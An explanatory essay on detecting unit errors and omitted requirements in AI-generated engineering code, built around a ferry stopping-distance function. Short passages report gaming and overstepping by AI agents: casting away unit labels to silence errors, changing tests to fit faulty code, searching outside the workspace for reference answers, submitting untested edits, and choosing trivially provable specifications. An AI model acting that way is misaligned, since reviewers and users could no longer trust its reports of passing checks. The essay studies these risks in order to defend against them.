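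Allen's language is a research design without loops, and it doesn't cover decibels or temperature scales with different zero points. Other tools have caught wrong conversion factors in more ordinary code. Allen describes Osprey, a checker for the C language that compares hand-written factors with the known sizes of units. In a test program, it found a miles-to-metres factor of 1,682 that should have been 1,609. Another checker found an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by dividing by a million instead of multiplying.

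### Checking code that has no labels

Most existing code doesn't label its units, so researchers have built analysers that work them out. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) presents Phriky-units, a tool for code that uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of libraries shared by many robots. The ROS documentation gives the units of standard data, such as metres per second for velocity. The researchers took three to four days to list the units of 246 items. Phriky-units carries these units through a program's assignments and calculations and reports any that don't match.

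Phriky-units checked 213 open-source robot systems in 108 minutes and found unit inconsistencies in 11% of them, the figure Allen cites. In one robot's code, the function that calculated the distance to a goal added metres to square metres. The robot's developers fixed the error as soon as the researchers asked about it.

When the tool had complete unit information for an expression, the researchers judged 40 of its 46 reports correct (87%). When that information was incomplete, they judged 64 of 171 correct (37%). All six false alarms in the first group came from hand-written vector products.

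The 11% figure may include harmless cases and leaves out every error that the tool missed, so it is not a rate of harmful bugs. Of the 40 correct reports, 33 concerned a variable that held different units at different times, which can be harmless if the programmer was only reusing a temporary variable. The researchers showed eight examples to ten people from robotics labs, who called the code problematic in 56% of their answers and said "maybe" in 34%.

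Phriky-units could find units for only a minority of variables. In 2018, Kate, Ore and colleagues built Phys, which also uses evidence from variable names. A variable whose name ends in "speed" probably holds a speed, so Phys gives this a starting probability of 0.7. It then combines the name with other clues, such as an assignment from a variable whose unit is already known, and picks the most likely unit. In 30 files, Phys found units for 783 variables, compared with 302 for Phriky-units. In 90 files, Phys reported 246 inconsistencies, and the researchers judged 210 of them (85%) to be real.

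One of these was in a robot's wheel controller, which subtracted a speed in metres per second from a rate of rotation. The wheels turned in the right direction but at the wrong speed, by an amount that depended on their radius. Kate and colleagues note that engineers often blame the controller for such a fault and adjust its settings, which can make the robot unstable.

Both tools treat centimetres and metres as the same unit, so they would accept every version of the ferry function. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a checker for drone software that distinguishes the two units. It stores the size of each unit as a power of ten beside the exponents, so a centimetre is a metre with a size of −2. A knot is about 10^−0.289 metres per second. The unconverted ferry result would therefore have a size of −0.577 instead of the 0 required for metres.

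Drone software needs this distinction because its messages mix units. MAVLink, a common format for those messages, has over 450 fields in metres and 35 in centimetres. It also has more than 100 in microseconds and 60 in milliseconds. In one bug, the drone program ArduPilot subtracted metres from centimetres when estimating the distance to an obstacle, so it could fail to detect that the drone would pass too close.

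SA4U takes some units from the files that define MAVLink's fields and infers others from simulated flights. If a variable always stays close to the simulator's altitude in metres, SA4U assigns metres to it. It also assigns metres to a target altitude, because the drone eventually reaches that altitude.

SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, two popular drone programs. Thirteen involved the frame of reference, such as whether a distance was relative to the vehicle or to a sensor. Two involved different units of the same dimension, including a missing conversion from milliseconds to microseconds. Phys found none of these bugs. But in five randomly chosen files, 12 of SA4U's 32 reports (38%) were false alarms.

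Most of the new bugs spanned several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that even simple manual tests tend to expose a unit error inside one function, while errors between functions go unnoticed because nobody has written down which units each function expects. A coding agent that writes and tests one function at a time could leave the same kind of error.

| Tool | Where it gets units | Separates metres from centimetres | Reports judged correct |
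|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-units | shared robot libraries | no | 87% with all units known, 37% otherwise |
| Phys | the same libraries, variable names, calculations | no | 85% |
| SA4U | message definitions, simulated flights | yes | 62% |

These percentages come from different code, and each team judged its own tool's reports, so they don't show which tool is the most accurate.

Types can also include coordinate frames. Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) used *PhysFrame* to check 180 ROS projects for code that mixes frames, such as using a position measured from a camera as if it were measured from the robot's body. The tool reported 190 inconsistencies, 154 of which they judged to be real. This kind of checker targets the error that sends a northbound ship east, which an ordinary unit checker can't detect.

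These studies show that unit errors are fairly common in code that people wrote. Phys flagged a unit inconsistency in 3.5% of 28,484 robot code files, and 45 of the 60 flagged files that the researchers sampled contained a real one. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which unit errors made up over 10% of the bugs in drone software, and over 30% of those errors caused a crash. Nearly every number in robot and drone software is a measurement, so the rate in other software is probably lower.

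### Mismatches that programmers intend

Some of the inconsistencies that count as real in these studies are deliberate. In *Is it a Bug?* (2024), Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 180 mismatches that Phys reported and tried to work out why each programmer had written the code that way. They found that only a minority were general programming errors, such as typing "dth" (a change in angle) instead of "vth" (a rate of turn).

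Other programmers knowingly took shortcuts. One used the constant 0.1 to limit both a speed in metres per second and a rate of turn in radians per second. The program works, but raising the speed limit later will also let the robot turn faster. Others stored an angle in a message field meant for a height, because a robot on a flat floor doesn't use the height.

A third group came from standard methods in robotics. For small angles, the sine of an angle is nearly equal to the angle in radians, so a program can save time by using the angle as a plain ratio. Robots that steer by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds often add or subtract the rate of turn and the forward speed:

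```text
left_speed = forward_speed - turn_rate
```

Canelas and colleagues argue that a checker should ignore mismatches of this last kind, warn about shortcuts and require developers to fix accidental errors. A developer who sees many warnings about correct code may distrust the tool and overlook a warning about a real error.

The argument is convincing for small angles but less so for the wheels. The full formula multiplies the rate of turn by half the distance between the wheels, which gives a speed and removes the mismatch. Leaving that length out amounts to assuming it is 1 metre. The programmer may have allowed for this elsewhere, but the code could be wrong on a robot of a different width. A project could require the programmer to write the missing length as a labelled constant, so that the code passes the check and readers can see the assumption.

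Robotics courses and forums teach the short version, so a model may use it by default in code for a robot whose wheels aren't 2 metres apart.

### How widely programmers use unit types

Tools for checking units have existed for decades. F# has units built in, and C++ has the Boost.Units library. *impunity* (Chevrot and Olive) describes a Python library that reads the unit labels on a function, checks them when Python defines the function, and adds conversions where needed. It does this before the function runs, so it doesn't slow the program down.

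Adding conversions automatically would fix the ferry function without anyone having to remember the factor, if the labels are right. Allen chose to require explicit conversions instead, partly because they help programmers keep track of rounding errors.

Few projects seem to use any of these tools. Ore and colleagues found that none of the 213 robot systems they studied used a language with built-in units, and only three used Boost.Units. Taylor and colleagues report that popular open-source drone software doesn't use unit libraries. A unit error can cause a crash in both fields, so use is unlikely to be much higher elsewhere, although neither study covered scientific or financial software.

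The usual explanation is the work of labelling variables with units. Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018) point out that a developer must decide which variables need a label and then choose the right label for each. The choice is hard even for people who know the field. In *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, 97 developers chose units for variables in robot code they had not seen before, and got only 51% right.

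A language model could do this work with much less effort, since it can label every variable with its unit as it writes the code. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether unit types reduce errors in generated code. A useful experiment would give models the same tasks with and without unit types, then compare the programs' outputs with independently calculated answers. Counting compiler errors wouldn't be enough, because a program can compile with the wrong unit labels.

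### Labels that the checker cannot verify

Suppose a coding agent writes the ferry function in F#, leaves out the conversion and gets an error because the result isn't in metres. The agent could add the factor of 0.5144, or it could write this:

```fsharp
let stoppingDistance (speed: float<kn>) : float<m> =
    let v = float speed * 1.0<m/s>
    v * v / (2.0 * 0.1<m/s^2>)
```

In this step, called a cast, "float speed" removes the label "knots", and multiplying by 1.0<m/s> adds the label "metres per second" without changing the number. The function now compiles and returns 500 metres. Nobody seems to have measured how often models do this, but it would resemble the cases where agents changed a correct test to fit faulty code.

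An agent may also use the wrong label from the start, for example labelling a raw number called "speed" as metres per second. The code then needs no cast and produces no error. Unit types can make this mistake harder to notice, because a reviewer who sees `float<m/s>` throughout the program may assume someone has checked the unit.

The risk of a unit error is greatest where numbers enter or leave the program, because files, sensors and network messages often carry no units. On the Mars Climate Orbiter, each of the two programs could have passed a unit checker on its own, because the mismatch was in the file between them. Inside a program, the checker can track a unit label through thousands of lines, so people need to verify only the labels at those points and any casts.

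A project can make this easier by allowing casts in only one file and having the build fail if they appear anywhere else. For the ferry, that file might contain a single line about speed:

```fsharp
let readSpeed () = rawLogValue () * 1.0<kn>   // speed log manual: output in knots
```

A reviewer can compare this line with the manual without reading the rest of the code. If a later pull request changes "kn" to "m/s", the change appears in the diff.

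If a machine-readable definition exists, the project can generate the unit labels from it instead of asking a model to choose them. MAVLink's definition files already list the unit of each field, and drone programs use these files to generate their data structures. The model then doesn't have to guess the units, but the definition must be correct and up to date. Taylor and colleagues traced one ArduPilot bug to a change in MAVLink's specification that the developers hadn't noticed.

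*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a compiler design that would attach a contract to data passing between programs or across a network, so that the sender and receiver interpret each number the same way. This would have worked for the orbiter's file if both programs had used the system. It would help less with a speed log from an outside supplier, because someone would still have to copy the unit from the manual into the contract.

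The most direct way to check a unit label is to compare the reading with a quantity whose unit is known, a method suggested by SA4U's simulated flights. If the ferry's satellite receiver shows 5 metres per second and its speed log reads about 9.7, the log is almost certainly reporting knots. A current can make speed through the water differ from speed over the ground, so the comparison should use still water or runs in both directions. A simulated speed log is weaker evidence if the model that wrote the function also wrote the simulation, because both may use metres per second for the same reason.

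## Tests and proofs drawn from the specification

Unit types can't detect a conversion factor with the wrong value or a missing rule. Finding those errors requires an expected answer from a source outside the code, such as the specification, a law of physics or a measurement. Each test below uses a fact about the ferry's stopping distance, but only one can find a wrong unit.

```python
def test_doubling():
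    # twice the speed, four times the distance
    ratio = stopping_distance(20, 0) / stopping_distance(10, 0)
    assert abs(ratio - 4) < 0.01

def test_anchor():
    # 10 knots is 5.144 m/s, and 5.144**2 / (2 * 0.1) is 132.3 m
    assert abs(stopping_distance(10, 0) - 132.3) < 1
```

| Version | At 10 knots | At 20 knots | Doubling test | Anchor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 132.3 m | 529.2 m | passes | passes |
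| Reads knots as metres per second | 500 m | 2,000 m | passes | fails |
| Reads knots as miles per hour | 99.9 m | 399.6 m | passes | fails |

An anchor test compares one output with a value that someone calculated without the program, in stated units. The doubling test is an example of metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as checking relations among several runs of a program instead of each output against a known answer. Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer for any particular input.

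### Which relations can reveal a wrong unit

One faulty function multiplies every distance by 3.78, and the other by 0.755. The doubling test divides one distance by another, so the constant factor cancels. More generally, a relation can't reveal a scale error if it stays true when every output is multiplied by the same number.

A relation can reveal the error if it ties the result to something the error doesn't affect. Suppose the ferry's software also accepts speeds in kilometres per hour. Ten knots is 18.52 km/h, so both inputs should give the same distance. If the code has the wrong factor for knots but the right one for kilometres per hour, it will return 99.9 metres for the speed in knots and 132.3 metres for the same speed in km/h.

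Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, proved a similar rule for programs that search for the cheapest or most profitable plan. Suppose a company must carry 1,000 passengers on two ferries, each of which carries 100 people and can make at most five trips, so both must make all five. The first ferry costs $200 a trip and the second costs $300, but the code multiplies the first ferry's cost by ten.

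| Change to the input | Expected effect | Correct total | Faulty total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $2,500 | $11,500 |
| First ferry's cost rises to $400 | total rises | $3,500 | $21,500 |
| The two ferries swap costs | total stays the same | $2,500 | $16,000 |

The faulty program passes the test that raises a cost but fails the one that swaps costs. Li and Hai planted 750 tenfold errors of this type in correct programs. Their tests caught 38.8%, nearly all by swapping, which works only if the problem contains two interchangeable items. They also doubled every cost or profit in each of 326 correct programs, and the tests caught none of these errors. Li and Hai call that error harmless because the best plan stays the same. It would be harmful in the stopping-distance function, where the captain relies on the number itself.

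The same limit applies to errors other than scale. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that imitate fluid simulations. One test renumbered the points of the simulation grid, which shouldn't affect the result. This test detected none of ten planted faults because the faulty versions didn't depend on the numbering either.

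They also stress that a failed test indicates a bug only if the relation it checks is valid. The doubling test assumes that the ferry slows at a constant rate. Water resistance grows with speed, so doubling a real ferry's speed would probably increase its stopping distance less than fourfold. A program that accounted for this would be more realistic but would fail the test.

Where relations do hold, they complement anchors. A function that returned 13.23 times the speed would pass the anchor test at 10 knots but fail the doubling test. If multiplying the speed by any number *k* multiplies the distance by *k*², and the distance at 10 knots is 132.3 metres, then the distance at speed *v* must be 132.3 × (*v*/10)². *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports that in programs that solve differential equations, relation-based tests found faults that tests with known special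 values could not.

An anchor catches an error only if its expected value is correct and its tolerance is tight enough. The 99.9-metre answer is 24.5% too low, so a tolerance of 25% would accept it. As the Mars Climate Orbiter's acceptance test showed, a person calculating the expected value by hand can make the same unit error, so each anchor should state the unit and its source document.

The anchor also needs protection from the agent. In early runs of the study by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents searched for the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated them. An agent that can read the expected value could fit its code to it, and an agent that can edit the test could change the value. It is safer to keep at least one anchor where the agent can neither read nor edit it.

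### Checks written by experts

*Chain of Unit-Physics* (Sharma and Raman, 2025) is the best-known attempt to guide a model with checks of this type. The model had to write a program to calculate ignition delay, the time a hot mixture of fuel and oxidiser takes to ignite, for hydrogen at 1,300 kelvin and normal atmospheric pressure. The program could take gas properties from Cantera, a chemistry library, but had to compute for itself how 12 quantities changed over time.

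Five commercial systems tried the task without the experts' checks. All could run Python and search the web, and all failed.

| System | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | called a Cantera function that doesn't exist, and assumed constant pressure instead of constant volume |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | reached a temperature of −56,199 K, and used a constant-pressure formula for a constant-volume gas |
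| Gemini 2.5 Pro | asked for a file that doesn't exist, and replaced errors with zeros so that the calculation continued |
| Codex | called a Cantera function that doesn't exist |
| Claude Code | reached a negative temperature, and used the same wrong formula as Sonnet |

The prompt didn't mention constant volume, so ChatGPT's assumption was partly a wrong guess about an unstated requirement. Several systems also chose a set of reactions designed for methane, although the fuel was hydrogen. Sharma and Raman think this happened because online documentation often mentions that set alongside "Cantera" and "ignition". If so, the systems were following a default convention, but Sharma and Raman didn't measure how often these mentions occur.

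Their own system started from checks that a human expert wrote before any code existed. The paper lists five typical checks, and the right-hand column applies the rule about scale errors to each.

| Check | Would a wrong unit break it? |
|---|---|
| The mass fractions of all the substances add up to 1 | only if the code uses percentages |
| Pressure = density × gas constant × temperature ÷ average molecular weight | yes, if one quantity is in the wrong unit |
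| Pressure and density are positive, and fractions and temperature stay within limits | only if the error is large enough |
| The share of nitrogen, which doesn't react, stays constant | no |
| Energies are in joules per kilogram and production rates in kg/m³ per second | yes, if the labels match the numbers |

The second check, the equation of state, is the most useful for catching unit errors because it connects separate quantities through a constant whose units are fixed. If a pressure of 1 atmosphere were entered as 1 instead of 101,325 pascals, the check would fail. The paper sets the tolerance for the first check at 10⁻¹⁶, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary floating-point numbers near 1, so a correct program could fail it.

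One model planned the work and others wrote up to four candidate programs at a time. The system ran the candidates, applied the expert's checks and reported any failures to the planning model. In the run the paper describes, a check failed because the program had the wrong set of reactions, and the next version corrected this. The system needed five or six rounds to produce a program that passed every check. Four of five repeated runs succeeded, and the fifth ran out of budget.

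The finished program gave an ignition delay of about 11.3 microseconds. Sharma and Raman compared it with a human expert's program at temperatures from 1,300 to 2,400 kelvin and found an average difference of 0.0031%. The generated program was also about a third faster and used about 30% less memory.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task and doesn't show how much the expert's checks contributed. The system also ran several candidates in parallel and revised them repeatedly, and Sharma and Raman didn't test it without the checks. They tested its underlying models alone, but those models couldn't run code. A program that wrongly held the pressure constant could also pass all five listed checks. The agreement with the expert's program is therefore better evidence than the passed checks, but most projects won't have such a program to compare against.

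### Later tests with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the ones in that experiment. In the November 2026 study by Hamdi and colleagues, the best model wrote correct engineering programs in 87.1% of attempts without running any code. The two results aren't directly comparable, because those tasks had detailed specifications and involved different physics. Still, total failure like what Sharma and Raman saw is probably much rarer now.

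Programs that run but give wrong results are still common, at least with models from earlier in 2026. For *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write 220 simulations for MOOSE, the software used in the graphene project. Each object in a MOOSE file adds a known term to an equation, so an ordinary program can reconstruct the equations the file will solve. They compared the reconstructed equations with a "physics contract", a list of the intended terms, boundary conditions, starting conditions, coefficients and treatment of time.

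The models then repaired their files using either error messages alone or the files' differences from the contract. The table shows what share of the 220 cases ran but scored below 0.85 out of 1 for matching the intended physics.

| Model | Repair from error messages | Repair from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.1% | 27.7% |

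The contract helped, but more than a quarter of the cases still ran with the wrong physics. One reason may be that a model wrote the contract used for repairs from the original request, and could have misread the request at that step too. The comparison is weakest on units. It checks the structure of the equations, and Song and colleagues warn that it can miss a coefficient of the wrong size buried in a chain of material definitions. It could therefore miss an error like the one in the graphene project, where carbon's molar mass was 1,000 times too large, so an anchor test would still be necessary.

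### A table of requirements, code and tests

An anchor test at 10 knots with a fresh reading passes whether or not the function checks the reading's age. To find an omission, someone has to start from the list of requirements and look for the code that meets each one.

Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes how a team at Salesforce derives tests from a specification and tracks them in what it calls a Compliance Matrix. The team first writes the specification, which includes measures of success, assumptions, open questions and failure conditions. Each measure of success becomes a test, and the team confirms that the test fails for the expected reason before an agent writes the code. The matrix then maps each measure to the code and the test that support it. Pandey includes this step because a test suite can pass even when nobody has written a test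 for one of the requirements.

Here is such a table for a ferry function that converts knots correctly but has no age check.

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept speed in knots | line that multiplies by 0.5144 | 10 knots gives 132.3 m |
| Return stopping distance in metres | return line | 10 knots gives 132.3 m |
| Reject readings older than 2 seconds | none | none |

All the existing tests pass, but the last row is empty. Filling it requires the age check and tests on both sides of the limit.

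```python
def test_age_limit():
    stopping_distance(10, 1.9)            # still fresh: must not raise an error
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        stopping_distance(10, 2.1)        # too old: must raise an error
```

This pair would also catch a function that compares the age with 2,000 because it expects milliseconds. But a row can be filled in and still be wrong, for example if an agent cites a test that never uses an old reading. Salesforce's rule that a test must fail before the code exists helps catch this mistake. Once the code exists, a reviewer can instead delete the age check and confirm that the cited test fails.

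Pandey reports one feature in detail, a control that disconnects a property in an app from its data source. The agents answered most of their questions by searching the existing code. A person had to decide only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it. The team chose to clear it, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow changed the measures of success and the tests before coding continued. The work produced six commits, over 4,500 passing tests and evidence for every measure of success. This is a company's account of its own process, without a comparison group or a count of later bugs, so it describes the method but gives limited evidence of its benefit.

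Li and Hai made 846 faulty versions of correct optimisation programs, each with one constraint missing. Tests based on a separate statement of the full problem caught 42.9% of the omissions, including all 270 for which that statement guaranteed a visible effect. Tests whose expected results came from the program itself caught none, because those expectations lacked the deleted constraint too.

For the same reason, the requirement table can't expose a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the ferry slows at 0.1 m/s² when empty but at 0.08 m/s² when full of cars. If the specification omits the load, the table has no row for it, so every row can be complete even though the full ferry's stopping distance is 25% longer than the program calculates. Writing down the assumptions beside the requirements gives someone who knows the ship a chance to notice the omission.

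### What a proof shows

A test runs code on a few inputs, while formal verification tries to prove that the code behaves correctly for every permitted input. Verification needs a formal specification, which states the required behaviour in a mathematical language that software can check. A program called a verifier then attempts the proof. If it succeeds, the code meets the formal specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification expresses what people wanted.

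The table shows three possible specifications for the distance that the ferry function returns, ignoring rounding.

| Formal specification | Correct function | Function that reads knots as metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| distance ≥ 0 | meets it | meets it |
| distance = speed² / 0.2 | doesn't meet it | meets it |
| distance = (0.5144 × speed)² / 0.2 | meets it | doesn't meet it |

The first specification is too weak to distinguish the two functions. The second repeats the unit error, so a verifier would accept the faulty function and reject the correct one. Only the third is useful, but it doesn't mention the age of the reading, so a function without the age check would also meet it.

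### When a model writes the formal specification

Formal specifications are slow to write, so having a model write them is tempting. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

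For the correct programs, the researchers varied what the models could see. The verifier accepted the most specifications when the models saw only the code.

| What the model saw | Specifications the verifier accepted |
|---|---|
| Code only | 22.7% |
| Requirement and code | 18.5% |
| Requirement and the function's inputs and outputs | 9.3% |

In one example, a shape starts as a single square cell and repeatedly adds every cell that shares a side with it, giving 1, 5, 13 cells and so on. The requirement defines each shape from the one before, while the code uses the direct formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier confirmed the match immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition, which was closer to the problem. But proving that this definition always agrees with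 the formula requires a proof by induction, which the verifier couldn't complete by itself.

The higher acceptance rate is therefore a poor reason to write specifications from code. A specification copied from the function that squares the speed in knots without converting it would also be easy to prove.

For each wrong program, the models received the requirement and the code but weren't told that the code was wrong. A specification that matches the requirement should make the proof fail. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the error. Most of the others received specifications that the verifier couldn't read, that misstated the requirement, or that the researchers' automatic method couldn't classify.

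The verifier accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 attempts (6.8%). In 111 of these, the specification repeated the code's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose it. The verifier also accepted few correct programs, so 185 (40%) of the 462 programs it accepted across the three models were wrong. That share depends on the benchmark, in which nearly two thirds of the programs were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong programs, it would be about 27%, which is still far too high to treat "verified" as "correct".

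Asking the models to work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before they saw the code made almost no difference on the wrong programs. Rounds of revision raised the share of faithful specifications from 25.0% to 29.5%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them. HoarePrompt, a simpler method in which a model describes in ordinary language what a program does at each step and then judges it, did better. Using GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of wrong ones. With formal specifications and the same model, 25.2% of correct programs and 3.7% of wrong ones were accepted, on a larger sample.

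The study probably understates what current models can do, because Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes. But contest problems are clearer than most real requirements, which would make the results too optimistic for ordinary projects. The study's automatic classification also agreed only moderately with human judgment, and it couldn't classify 42% of GPT-5.5's readable specifications.

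Other work on older models has found the same weakness. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to ten attempts to write provable versions of ten small Python functions. When a full specification was hard to prove, the model used the simplest one instead. For a sorting function, a simple specification might require only that the output be in order, and a function that always returns an empty list would meet it. *Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows specifications that passed verification but described nothing the code did.

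A proof is still useful if a person checks the specification, which is usually much shorter than the code. Cases with known answers can help with that check. Wang and colleagues classified specifications partly by testing whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. In the ferry example, a specification that allows 500 metres at 10 knots is wrong, even if the verifier has proved that the code meets it.

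### Checks at release

The remaining checks run the complete software, with its real inputs, shortly before or after it goes into use. They must use the exact version that will be released. One of the agent programs that Hamdi and colleagues tested allowed an agent to submit code if the latest run had ended without a crash, even if the code had changed since. That program accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its code after testing and submitted the new version unchecked.

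| Check | Reads knots as metres per second | Reads knots as miles per hour | No age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted program | caught | caught | only if the inputs include old readings |
| Replay of recorded voyages | caught | only if the recorded stops are accurate enough | only if a recording includes a frozen log |
| Upper limit of 200 m | caught above 6.3 knots | missed | missed |
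| Staged rollout | probably caught at the first docking | only if someone measures the distance | only if the log freezes during the trial |

**Comparison with a trusted program.** The ferry company may already have a program that has given good stopping distances for years. Running it and the new program on the same speeds would expose either unit error at any speed above zero. The trusted program has to be independent, because a second program that the same model wrote from the same ticket could return the same 99.9 metres. The comparison finds the missing age check only if someone includes an old reading and the trusted program rejects it.

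**Replay of recorded data.** The company can run the code on speed readings from past voyages and compare the predicted distances with where the ferry actually stopped. A prediction of 500 metres would be obviously wrong. One of 99.9 metres is harder to catch, because crews don't brake equally hard every time and a difference of a quarter could look like normal variation. A few measured stops at the standard braking rate would show whether the prediction is wrong. *Testing Scientific Software* points out that a mismatch with reference data may also mean that the equation is unsuitable and the code is fine. Replay can fail to reveal the missing age check if the replay software stamps each reading with the current time, because every reading then looks fresh.

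**Range limits.** Suppose the ferry's top speed is 12 knots, at which it needs 190 metres to stop, and the software raises an alarm for any distance above 200 metres. The function that reads knots as metres per second sets off the alarm at speeds above 6.3 knots. At 6 knots it returns 180 metres, which is within the limit, but the right answer is 47.6. The function that reads knots as miles per hour returns at most 144 metres, so it never sets off the alarm. Range limits are easy to add and catch large errors while the software is in use, but they miss wrong answers that fall within the range.

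**Staged rollout.** The company can first run the new function without showing its results to the captain, then use it on one ferry, and then on the whole fleet. This limits the damage from whatever the other checks missed, but it finds rare problems slowly. If the speed log freezes on one crossing in 1,000, a trial of 100 crossings has less than a 10% chance of including a freeze. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 crossings. A much quicker test is to disconnect the speed log during a trial in open water and see whether the display still shows a distance after 2 seconds.
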